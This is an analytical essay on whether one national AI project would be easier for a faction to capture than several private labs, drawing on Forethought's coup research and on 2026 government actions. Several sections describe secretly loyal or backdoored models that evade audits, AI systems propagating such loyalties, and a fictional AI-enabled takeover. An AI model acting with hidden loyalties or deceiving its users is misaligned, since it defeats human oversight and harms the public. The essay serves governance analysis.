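# Is One National AI Project Easier for a Faction to Capture Than Many Private Labs?

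## What capture means and who controls advanced AI now

A handful of private companies train the most advanced AI models in the United States. Since 2024, a congressional commission and a number of writers have suggested that the federal government run this work as one large project, much as it built the first atomic bombs. Most of the debate over that idea has been about competition with China and whether anyone can keep very capable AI systems under control. A separate, domestic question is whether a president, a group of officials or the project's own managers would find one national project easier or harder to take over than a set of rival companies. Answering it requires knowing what there is to take over and who controls it now.

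### Weights, compute and custody

A trained AI model is stored as a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to what a user types. Engineers produce the weights by running a learning program over huge quantities of text and other data. Training and running a model both take compute, which means specialised chips and the data centres that house, power and cool them. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips at once, while answering one user's question takes only a few. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model or train it further to remove restrictions or add new behaviours, and the company that made it normally couldn't stop them.

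Custody means physical and technical control over weights and compute: the keys to the building, the administrator's passwords, the ability to cut the power. It differs from legal title, which only settles who ought to have control. A model's owner often lacks full custody of it, because AI companies rent much of their hardware from cloud providers, whose machines then hold the models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* gives an example from 2026. Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, reportedly told US officials about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5. The government temporarily restricted access to the model, so Anthropic did not decide alone who could use it, even though it still owned it.

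The United States now has distributed development, in which several separately owned companies each train their own most advanced models. In a consolidated project, one body led or controlled by the government would do all of the country's most advanced training. The engineers might be the same people, perhaps even on the same payrolls, but a single chain of command would decide what to train and who may use it.

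*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares two scenarios close to these, a "US National Project" and a "Light-Touch" world like today's. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They rate the risk of "bad lock-in", in which harmful conditions such as a stable global dictatorship become permanent, as high under the national project and medium in the light-touch world. They rate the risk of misuse by malicious outsiders as low under the project and high in the light-touch world, because a central body can apply safeguards everywhere and keep dangerous models from spreading. These ratings are the researchers' own judgments. They also don't apply directly to domestic capture, because the project in the scenario aims to establish American control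 over AI worldwide, and a consolidated project need not have that aim.

### What counts as capture

Capture means a faction gains effective control over what advanced AI is built or used to do, whether or not legal ownership changes. A faction is a person or small group that pursues its own power by acting beyond the authority given to it by law or by any office it holds.

Under this definition, a company's ownership is a poor guide to whether its AI has been captured. A general who copies the weights and runs them on a military cluster has captured the AI, even though the company's owners haven't changed. If the government buys the company under a statute, pays compensation and runs it for the purposes Congress set, that isn't capture, though the purchase may still be a bad idea.

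Much of what the US government did with AI companies in 2026 looks like ordinary purchase, regulation or direction of its own staff. In June President Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering the national security agencies to adopt commercial and open-source AI faster, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reported that agencies got 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly take on models from several vendors. An executive order from around the same time offers companies a voluntary 30-day process for showing new models to government evaluators before release, without creating a licensing regime. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026) described talks about giving the government a share of OpenAI that would be too small to let it direct the company.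 The Cairo Review calls such steps "soft nationalization", in which the state gains leverage over companies that remain in private hands.

Capture is hard to identify when nobody is sure what the law entitles officials to do. In the Fable 5 episode, the government gave no evidence or specifics for its concern, and The Cairo Review found no clear answer to who had authority to hold back a finished model. It reported nothing to suggest that the officials wanted power for themselves, so the episode doesn't qualify as capture. But an observer can't apply the definition with confidence here, because the limits of the officials' authority were unclear. The definition also misses a governing party that first changes the law by proper procedure and then uses AI to make itself impossible to remove, because the party stays within its legal entitlements at every step.

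### Three kinds of faction

To control an advanced model, a faction would need its weights, enough compute to run it at a useful scale, people able to operate and adapt it, and final authority over its use. It would need fewer people as models take over more of the technical work. Some factions start with much more of what they need than others.

Consolidation looks most clearly dangerous when the faction is an elected executive who exceeds the powers of the office. Such an executive already commands the armed forces, runs agencies that use the models, and can award or cancel contracts. But while development stays distributed, companies hold the weights and employ most of the skilled staff, so an American president has to obtain them by agreement, by legal order, or by pressure of the kind the Defense Department applied to Anthropic in early 2026. In a consolidated project, the executive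 branch would already control the staff and the machines, and the president would mostly need subordinates to obey.

Officials or officers acting without the executive cannot give lawful orders, so they need secrecy or speed, and a site within their reach that holds both model weights and compute. Such sites already exist on a small scale, since Anthropic had put its Claude models into classified government systems before its dispute with the Pentagon. A consolidated project would put the best models, and the compute for training new ones, behind guards whom the plotters might command. But there would be fewer sites to watch, and a president who feared a plot would have strong reason to watch them.

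The leaders of an AI organisation already have much of what any other group would need to acquire. They hold the weights, employ the staff and decide how the models are used day to day, though they may rent their compute. They have no army, police or public authority. Merging the companies would leave fewer leaders in a position to attempt capture, because most of today's chief executives would lose that control, and it would put whoever ran the project under government supervision. But that director would no longer have rivals with comparable models, and so would gain more from a successful capture.

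One project may therefore be easier for a president to capture than many companies, but harder for a chief executive, so an argument about one of them may not apply to the other. An attempt could also mix the types. For example, a president with a willing chief executive would have nearly everything on the list.

### The companies and their owners

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of six leading companies joined Trump in a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. Nvidia is chiefly a maker of chips. Of the other five, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the strongest models open to the public. Control of the five looks like this in December 2026:

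- Anthropic: an independent trust elects most of the directors, while one special share, held by the seven founders' company, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).
- OpenAI: the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% and appoints the board, while Microsoft holds 27% and does not, by the account of Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*
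- Google: it belongs to Alphabet, a listed company in which the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half the votes through special shares.
- Meta: also listed, with a majority of the votes in the hands of its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.
- SpaceXAI: part of the rocket company SpaceX, where Elon Musk has 84% of the votes, a figure from Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Selling shares to the public has done little to spread this control. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq in November after raising a record $81.3 billion, and SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Both are now publicly traded, but neither has given outside shareholders a majority of the general votes. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but had not set a date, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential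 stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Its nonprofit parent remains in control after a restructuring and held an interest worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI have bodies that could in principle restrain their managers, though the strength of Anthropic's is debatable. Anthropic's trust picks most of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the founders largely to run the company for as long as enough of them stay. Meta and SpaceX each have one man who can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Distributed development in America now means a few companies, each with a few people at the top.

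No consolidated national project exists. In June 2026, The Cairo Review wrote that the United States was "not close to formal nationalization". It expected the leading companies to stay privately owned but to operate increasingly like regulated strategic infrastructure.

### Calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI

The best-known call for a national project came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its 2024 report recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The commission's detailed proposals would have given AI, cloud and data-centre firms multi-year contracts,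 funding, and priority for their supplies under defence rules. Congress could have adopted all of these proposals and kept development distributed among private companies, even though the Manhattan Project comparison suggests merging them.

Essays had described something closer to a consolidated project. Barnett and Scher based their national-project scenario on stories told by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Barnett and Scher advise against such a project because they consider it too likely to end in war or in humans losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues also oppose a race, because a rival might win it, it might start a war, and the AI might escape control. Domestic capture gets little space in either work. Barnett and Scher put "authoritarian power grabs" last in a list of seven challenges for a national project, and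 Rendall and colleagues do not include domestic capture among the three dangers on which they base their case.

A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The Cairo Review interpreted the phrase as contingency planning, not a sign of an imminent takeover. It thought the government would most likely start with reporting duties, then set conditions on training and release, and then move to classified development work inside private companies. Outright nationalisation would become a serious option only if those stages failed or a crisis came. The possible triggers it named included a model with alarming abilities in hacking or biology, heavy military dependence on the companies, and a Chinese breakthrough. If that forecast is right, the people designing a consolidated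 project would probably have little time to think about who inside it could refuse an order.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced on 4 October 2026 is a task force of senior officials that coordinates federal policy, not a national AI project. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The group reports to Trump and to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

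Trump did not initially say what powers the Super Intelligence Force would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It was told to report within 120 days on the technology's risks and opportunities (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). Its members started the 120-day period by adopting a charter on 15 October, and they asked the president's council of science advisers to assess three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The Force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

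None of these accounts describes the Force as holding model weights or compute, employing engineers to train models, or deciding what a company may build. It is not a consolidated project by the definition above, or the beginnings of one. However, it does give the White House a regular channel to the companies, staffed by people who control intelligence work, military technology, and consumer and competition enforcement. That channel would be useful to a president inclined to exceed the powers of the office.

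Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, expects the Force to let the six companies set up a self-regulatory organisation, with voluntary guidance from the government. Clayton knows the model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar body for stockbrokers. Nguyen also expects the Force to consider whether the government needs new executive or statutory powers over the arrangement. The Force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

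## The case that a single project is easier to capture

The Super Intelligence Force leaves the AI companies separate. Merging them would be a far bigger step. The fullest argument that a merger would make capture easier comes from Forethought, a research institute that studies how the transition to very advanced AI might go. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson made it in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). In April 2025, they and Lukas Finnveden published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a longer report on how a small group could use AI to take over a country. A coup goes further than capture because the faction seizes the government as well as the AI. But in most of the report's scenarios, the plotters first get control of the AI, which a merger might make easier.

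### What rival companies provide

An outsider can rarely tell whether an AI company has trained its models honestly. Engineers at competing companies are better able to tell because they build the same kind of system, and their employers would profit if a competitor were disgraced. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to leave fewer people with both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. A merger would also remove a reason for good behaviour, since a company whose models seem to favour their maker can lose customers to a competitor.

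Competition also spreads access to AI. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses sales to one that doesn't, so companies sell better systems sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project would face no such pressure, so Hadshar and Davidson expect everyone outside it to have less capable AI. These outsiders would include those most likely to resist a capture, such as judges, legislators, reporters and opposition parties.

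Forethought's coup report gives a reason to discount this point somewhat. It predicts that developers will withhold their most powerful capabilities, such as weapons research and advanced hacking, from the public on safety grounds. A plotter would want exactly those capabilities, which competition spreads least. Separate companies would still prevent a monopoly, because each company's staff would have such capabilities even if no company sold them.

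Merging the companies would also bring AI development closer to the government. Hadshar and Davidson reason that officials will want to work with the leading developers however many there are, but there is only one president, and any administration has limited attention. A single project would get all of that attention. It would then gain resources unrelated to AI, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. This is the most speculative of their arguments, since a busy administration can delegate. The Super Intelligence Force already gives the White House a channel to several companies at once. But each official who handles a company is one more person who might have to go along with a capture.

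### Checks that rest on policy

Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that a single project could avoid being a crude monopoly, for example by licensing its models to many firms and operating under legal limits on its powers. But they think any such arrangement would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and therefore easier to reverse.

Suppose a rule obliges the project to let outside firms sell access to its newest model, and the director delays one release by six months, citing security. Someone has to notice, decide that the reason is a pretext, and force the director to comply, and that person may work for the same president as the director. If one of several competing companies delays a release that long, its customers start to leave without any official having to act. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would make a project obey its checks once it became enormously powerful, and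 they had seen no plan that came close to answering this.

Rules that depend on people's willingness to uphold them can last a long time, as elections and constitutional courts have in many countries. They last partly because the people who defend them have power of their own. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper on what might follow if AI research began to speed itself up, says that companies, states and branches of government can restrain one another only as long as none of them becomes far better than the rest at making and carrying out plans. Someone with privileged or secret access to the best systems could, for instance, use them to persuade key decision-makers one by one.

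People planning for a national project accept part of the argument. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to run one, warns that superintelligence would concentrate power in unprecedented ways and that traditional checks and balances were not designed for it. It proposes something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. The comparison is awkward because American nuclear procedure restrains everyone except the president, who has sole authority to order a launch.

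Hadshar and Davidson call their work a rough research note and consider it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall. Their best guess is "probably net bad", because of power concentration. They think a merger might increase concentration massively or only a little, depending on the project's design and on how concentrated the industry would become without it.

They also say they could be wrong if one project could protect its weights from theft when several could not, if regulation failed to stop companies from cutting corners to beat one another, or if the danger of AI escaping human control outweighed the danger of a coup. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend) below 10%, and say that many people's estimates are higher. A reader who puts it at 50% and thinks a merger would reduce it could accept everything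 they say about capture and still want a single project.

Later work from the same institute favours a government-led project in some circumstances. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a future in which the first project to build AGI gains such a large lead that it ends up governing the world. It points out that a government can monitor a company and take it over by force if it grows too powerful, but that this check does not apply to a project the government itself leads. It still favours a government-led project in that future, provided several democracies share control, partly because corporate governance was never meant for political power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) also tentatively favours a multinational project. It considers dictatorship more likely to result from a project run by the United States alone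 than from a multinational one. It also lists concentration and abuse of power among the disadvantages of any centralised project compared with regulated private companies. The arguments in both papers count most against a project that one government controls alone.

### Secret loyalties, exclusive access and a single supplier

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a single project would help a plotter in practice. One method is to plant a secret loyalty in a model. Kwon and colleagues, as cited in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, define a model as having a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this. Their paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, says that developers can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into openly available models, and that auditors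 who see only a model's answers don't detect them.

In 2025, a project leader who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model would have needed a lot of technical work from other people, any of whom might have revealed the plan. In its coup report, Forethought expects this protection to weaken once AI systems can do AI research, because the leader could then have them do all the work. So far, this argument applies equally to a private company and a national project.

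A loyalty hidden in an AI system would be harder to find if there were only one project. An auditor needs to know roughly as much about hiding loyalties as the people who hide them, and the people in a single project would know far more than anyone outside it. The project could audit itself, but its auditors would use its own AI systems, which might have the same hidden loyalty. If a disloyal system then went into service, the government would have no comparable system from another developer to monitor it.

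Exclusive access could do harm even if every model were honest. With one project, fewer independent developers would have frontier capabilities, and the project would have no competitors for market share pushing it to share its own. The project's leaders could cite security as a reason to keep the best systems to themselves. In one of the report's scenarios, a head of state moves all frontier development into a new agency and gains sole use of a huge AI workforce with superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion and legal analysis. His party wins landslide elections with precisely targeted messages. He surveils the population, prosecutes opponents selectively, and stages a cyberattack that appears to come from abroad. He uses the attack to justify emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

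If there had been a second developer, the opposition could have bought campaign and legal advice of similar quality, and independent analysts with comparable models might have traced the cyberattack to its real source. Neither would have been certain to change the outcome, and a head of state with emergency powers could have tried to shut the second developer down. But he would have had to do that openly, while other people had capable AI to advise them on how to respond.

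Relying on one project for all government and military AI is another weakness, because a single hidden loyalty or software flaw can affect every system at once. The report describes a scenario in which a government centralises AI and senior officials, including the president, keep the most advanced hacking tools for themselves. When the legislature resists, the president hacks a wide range of military AI systems at the same time, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. Systems built by several independent developers would be less likely to share the same flaws.

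Even if several companies build AI, the government may not use more than one. In another of the report's scenarios, the military can choose among a number of outside AI advisers, but most personnel use the same one because it is the best. Officers plotting a coup hack it, and it tells all its users at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

### Project Prometheus, with a rival added

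The report brings these dangers together in a fictional case. In 2030 the US government launches Project Prometheus, which puts frontier AI development and compute under a single authority in order to build superintelligence for national security. The project's leader, Dr Nathan Reeves, has very broad authority. The scenario has no competitor able to match the project. The effect of rivalry becomes clearer if one adds a private company with equally capable models and follows the story step by step:

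1. Prometheus develops an AI system that can improve itself, and Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. A rival could do little here. It might hire the departing researchers and learn what they had seen, but it couldn't reverse another organisation's staffing decisions.
2. Reeves fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. This is the rival's earliest chance to intervene, by selling its own models to the Pentagon and the White House. Officials would then have advice as good as his. The plan would also lose much of its point, because Reeves could no longer control the Pentagon's weapons just by corrupting his own systems.
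3. His AI workforce builds the loyalty into every new system, and each generation passes it to the next. A rival couldn't see this or stop it. Reeves has now captured the project, although no other human knows.
4. Outside organisations test the systems rigorously and find nothing, because Prometheus has moved far ahead of everyone else. A rival with equal knowledge would have its best opportunity here. It could audit the models, provided somebody gave it access to their internal workings and training records.
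5. The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that all secretly obey Reeves. A rival could have supplied some of them, or the means of switching them off. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson imagines a robot that runs on one company's system while another company's system can shut it down.
6. The president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power. Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state, and military leaders cannot countermand the machines. Unless the rival's systems were already in place, it would now be too late for them to help.

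So the rival could matter through the advice it sold, the audits it ran and the military equipment it supplied. But somebody would have to commission the audits and grant the access they require, and the Pentagon would have to accept the cost of buying from two suppliers. A government that left the companies separate but bought everything from one of them would lose most of the benefit.

Dividing the arsenal between rival developers might not be enough to prevent a takeover. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with secret control of about 10% of military AI systems if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. The rival's robots would therefore have to intervene, and somebody would have to decide in advance when and on whose orders. But Davidson doubts that planting secret loyalties throughout a military would be as simple as such scenarios suggest. Real forces would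 use hundreds of specialised AI systems that interact in complicated ways, and contractors and security staff would review the designs, so hidden control over all of them might be infeasible.

Reeves, a project leader, depends on having much better AI than anyone who might check him. The head of a private company with the same lead could follow most of the same steps. The scenario therefore counts against consolidation only to the extent that consolidation creates or prolongs such a lead.

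### A project built in a race

Many calls for a national project come from people who want the United States to reach superintelligence before China. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this motive would make the project dangerous to democracy at home. They start from an assumption behind the race, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage over every other country. If so, whoever controlled it inside the United States would have the same advantage over the rest of the country. They think this would make a successful coup far more likely and leave democracy dependent on the goodwill and competence of a few people.

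The race would weaken the public's ability to prevent this. A project trying to win would have to work quickly, in secret and without public input. Yet a superintelligent system fit for a democracy would need principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason that people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers would have to work out those principles, and elected representatives would have to oversee the result. Katzke and Futerman doubt that this can be done without the time and openness that a race takes away. They conclude that even if the system were controllable, the process that produced it would be unaccountable, and that liberal democracy would be unlikely to survive an American victory.

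Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on the premise that AI would give whoever controls it a decisive advantage. They adopt this premise to criticise the people who hold it, and don't try to show that it is true. If AI improves military power gradually enough for others to keep up, both the advantage abroad and the danger at home shrink. They also list a single company among the possible holders of this power, along with a project leader and a part of the national security establishment. Companies can race too, and they keep secrets from one another and from the public, so the argument is against racing under any form of ownership. A government project could add official classification, which could keep the details from most members of Congress and would expose employees to prosecution for disclosing them.

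### If the number of companies shrinks anyway

All these comparisons set one project against several developers, but several might not survive. *AI-Enabled Coups* predicts that the number of frontier developers will fall. It cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and says data centres could cost hundreds of billions. An industry with huge upfront costs and low costs for each extra customer has many of the features of a natural monopoly. AI that speeds up AI research could also carry one developer far ahead of the rest. Hadshar and Davidson accept that if the market were going to leave only one company anyway, a government merger would add much less concentration than it seems to.

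The number of developers at the very top had not shrunk by the end of 2026. When the coup report appeared in April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The same three train the strongest public models in December 2026. Twenty months is too short to show whether the number will shrink, especially as costs keep rising.

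Hadshar and Davidson answer that rising costs point to fewer projects, though not necessarily to one. Let *C* be the cost of training a frontier system and *R* the total revenue that such systems earn. Two companies that split the revenue equally can each cover their costs when *R* exceeds 2*C*, and *n* companies can when *R* exceeds *nC*. This is optimistic, because *R* is unlikely to stay fixed. Hadshar and Davidson say that competition makes companies sell for less, and lower prices could reduce total revenue as more companies enter. They also mention forces that work against consolidation, including the extra innovation that competition can bring and the legal pressure against monopolies. On national security, they note that a government can be heavily involved through contracts and partnerships without merging companies.

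A few companies may be enough to protect against capture. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that two separate labs would give much of the protection, since they could train their systems independently, check each other's systems for secret loyalties, and both supply the military. On this view, going from five companies to two would reduce protection relatively little, while going from two to one would reduce it seriously. The case against a merger would therefore be stronger if the industry were shrinking but still had two comparable developers, because merging them would remove the last independent check.

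The objection has more force if one company pulls so far ahead that the others can no longer understand or audit its models. The country would still have several companies, but only one would matter. Hadshar and Davidson take this danger seriously, though they think outside oversight and rules on sharing models could make it very unlikely. Even then, unlike with a national project, the government would be separate from the leading developer and would have an army and the legal power to intervene. A national project's lead might also last longer. Forethought's coup report says government centralisation could secure a lead of many years, whereas a company's rivals would remain free to try to catch up.

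## The case that separate companies give little protection

Forethought's argument depends on companies being able to refuse a government that doesn't own them. The opposing argument is that an executive branch that decides whether a company gets contracts, export permission and electricity can direct it without owning it. If so, a president could get much of what a consolidated project offers while the companies kept their own shareholders and boards. Most of the writing behind this position forecasts what officials will do for national security and barely covers factions, so applying it to capture requires a further inference.

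### Control without ownership

Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, argued against Aschenbrenner's prediction that the government would merge the leading labs. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than a trillion dollars, and their AI work was too entangled with their other business to remove cleanly. Officials who credit private competition for America's lead would also hesitate to end it. Cheng and Katzke instead expected soft nationalisation, in which the government gains more control over private AI companies with each policy it adds, and outright nationalisation only as a last resort. They listed thirteen groups of these policies, or "levers". The mildest are ordinary oversight, such as incident reports, and they concede that "soft nationalisation" is a poor name for those. The strongest include government approval of a company's executives and central allocation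 of compute.

In a later comment on the essay, one of its authors wrote that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) likewise expects the state to seek authority over strategic uses of AI but not ownership of the technology. A faction might also want only limited control. To watch its opponents or plan a coup, it would need a capable model without restrictions on those uses, and could ignore the rest of the company's business.

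The government's power over a company works the same way whatever the motives of the official using it. A company told to cut off some users, or to drop a restriction for the military, often can't tell whether the official behind the request is protecting the country or himself.

The Cairo Review forecasts a path in four stages, from reporting duties to nationalisation, and each stage would give a faction a different advantage. The first stage, visibility, includes voluntary government tests of new models, which five companies had agreed to by June 2026. A president who meant to abuse AI would learn from the results which model to seek and which company to pressure. Under the second stage, conditional permission, officials could keep a model from the public while agencies continued to use it, which would give the government exclusive access without a merger. In the third stage, operational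 integration, the government gets priority access to chips and electricity, and some of the models are guarded by people who answer to the executive. A faction that already had the advantages of these three stages might not need the last one, seizure.

### How the levers work on a company

An agency can set terms that a company must accept to win a contract. In 2026 the Defense Department pressed AI companies to accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* objects that what counts as lawful depends partly on classified interpretations and executive discretion. In a capture, members of the faction might be making those interpretations. One company's refusal can also serve as a warning to others. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*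 (2026), someone involved in the dispute acknowledged that it was a useful way to set the tone for talks with three rivals.

A security designation makes an AI developer lose much more than one contract. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term it normally keeps for foreign adversaries. *An Open Letter to the Department of War and Congress*, a protest by people in the technology industry, quotes the announcement, which was addressed to every contractor, supplier and partner of the military. Such a label forces a company that sells to both the Pentagon and the AI developer to choose between them, so the government gets other businesses to impose most of the punishment.

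Export rules work fastest. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence before exporting a particular product. Lawfare explains that the requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation needs. The rules also count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a letter can restrict what a company shares with its own foreign staff. In June 2026 Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with a letter covering its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and took both offline for everyone.

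The power to grant exemptions matters as much as the power to restrict, because the official who grants them decides who gets the strongest models. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 requirement, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The letters can also put pressure on companies to accept voluntary arrangements. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) raises the question of how free companies are to decline the government's pre-release review of new models, now that they have seen what Commerce can do to a model already on sale. A company about to sell shares could lose investors as well as foreign customers. Fortune (2026) noted that the June order could put investors off Anthropic's planned listing.

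Pressure through permits and power supply works more slowly and attracts less attention. A large data centre needs building approval and a connection to the grid. An agency could put a developer behind its rivals just by delaying either one for a few months without explanation. But state and local authorities decide many of these approvals, so a president has less control over them than over export letters.

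An equity stake can bring votes, board seats or a "golden share", which lets its holder veto major decisions. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, doubt that a company can negotiate freely over a "voluntary" stake when the buyer also controls its contracts, antitrust scrutiny and regulatory approvals. The Trump administration has taken stakes in more than 20 companies since 2025. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks public stakes could be useful, but would put them in a separate fund with capped or suspended votes and no power over what models produce. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, by contrast, would give the government a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, which Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, says include chipmakers. The government would use its votes and board seats to block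 harmful decisions. If presidential appointees cast those votes, the government would come close to commanding the companies.

Officials can also pressure a cloud provider instead of the AI company. The provider can report a customer's security flaws, suspend its service or decline to host a model. A few providers serve several AI companies, so pressure on one could affect more than one developer. The Cairo Review says cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of AI. Amazon's part in the June order remains uncertain. The official in charge of export controls would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global.

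### Why refusing alone achieves little

Suppose the government asks two companies with equally good models, A and B, to drop a limit on using their models for domestic surveillance. The contract is worth 4 units, which they split if both comply. If only one complies, it gets all 4, and the other gets −1 because it loses the sale and suffers a penalty such as a security designation. If both refuse, neither gets the contract, but the limit stays in place. Each company values that outcome at 3, counting its reputation, its principles and the staff who might otherwise leave. The table gives A's payoff first.

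| | B complies | B refuses |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A complies** | 2, 2 | 4, −1 |
| **A refuses** | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If A expects B to comply, A gets 2 by complying and −1 by refusing, and the government gets its surveillance model either way. If A expects B to refuse, A still does better by complying, with 4 instead of 3. The same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both comply and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had refused.

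Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that a buyer who dislikes one seller's terms can find another, as the Pentagon did when it turned to OpenAI. According to Just Security, rivals are tempted to fill the gap because they can expect large, stable contracts and political goodwill.

Joint refusal becomes stable if each company values the limit more than the whole contract. If the limit is worth 5 to each company instead of 3, A does better by refusing as long as B refuses too. But if A expects B to comply, A still complies. Joint refusal and joint compliance are then both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

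Political scientists have studied the same difficulty among people who might resist a ruler. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Dragu and Polborn apply a similar idea to administrators whom a government orders to violate rights. If everyone knows the legal limits, and knows that everyone else knows them, each administrator can better predict whether colleagues will refuse.

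More than 200 Google and OpenAI employees used this reasoning in a February 2026 letter, which said that the Pentagon's strategy of dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (reported in Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). They are right if the limit is worth 5 to each company. If it is worth 3, a company would gain by complying even if it were certain that its rival would refuse, so knowing each other's positions wouldn't be enough.

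The companies could instead agree on a penalty for complying. In the original game, any penalty above 1 unit would work, because it would bring the lone complier's payoff below 3. But somebody would have to enforce it, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that an agreement among the frontier labs does not bind them. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leading AI companies were creating a joint self-governing structure in October. That structure might one day hold its members to such a pledge. Competition law could be an obstacle, since rivals who agree to refuse a customer may be running an illegal boycott.

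Repeating the game also helps. Suppose the companies face the same choice every year, and each refuses until the other complies, then complies for good. Let *d* be how much a company values next year's payoff relative to this year's. Refusing every year is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Complying now is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), because the complier takes the whole contract this year and splits it every year after that. Refusal is at least as good when *d* is at least ½. Repetition might therefore sustain a limit through years of routine purchases, but it offers much less protection against capture, because a faction that succeeds may prevent any further rounds.

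The game understates the power of refusal in one respect, because it assumes that the government can switch suppliers at once. In February 2026 Claude was the only model in the military's classified systems, and an official told Axios that replacing it would be hugely disruptive. A company that refuses alone may therefore delay a plot by months. If every company refused, the government would find it hard to punish them all, because it would then have no supplier. Just Security says that the scarcity of frontier models gives the companies leverage only if they use it together.

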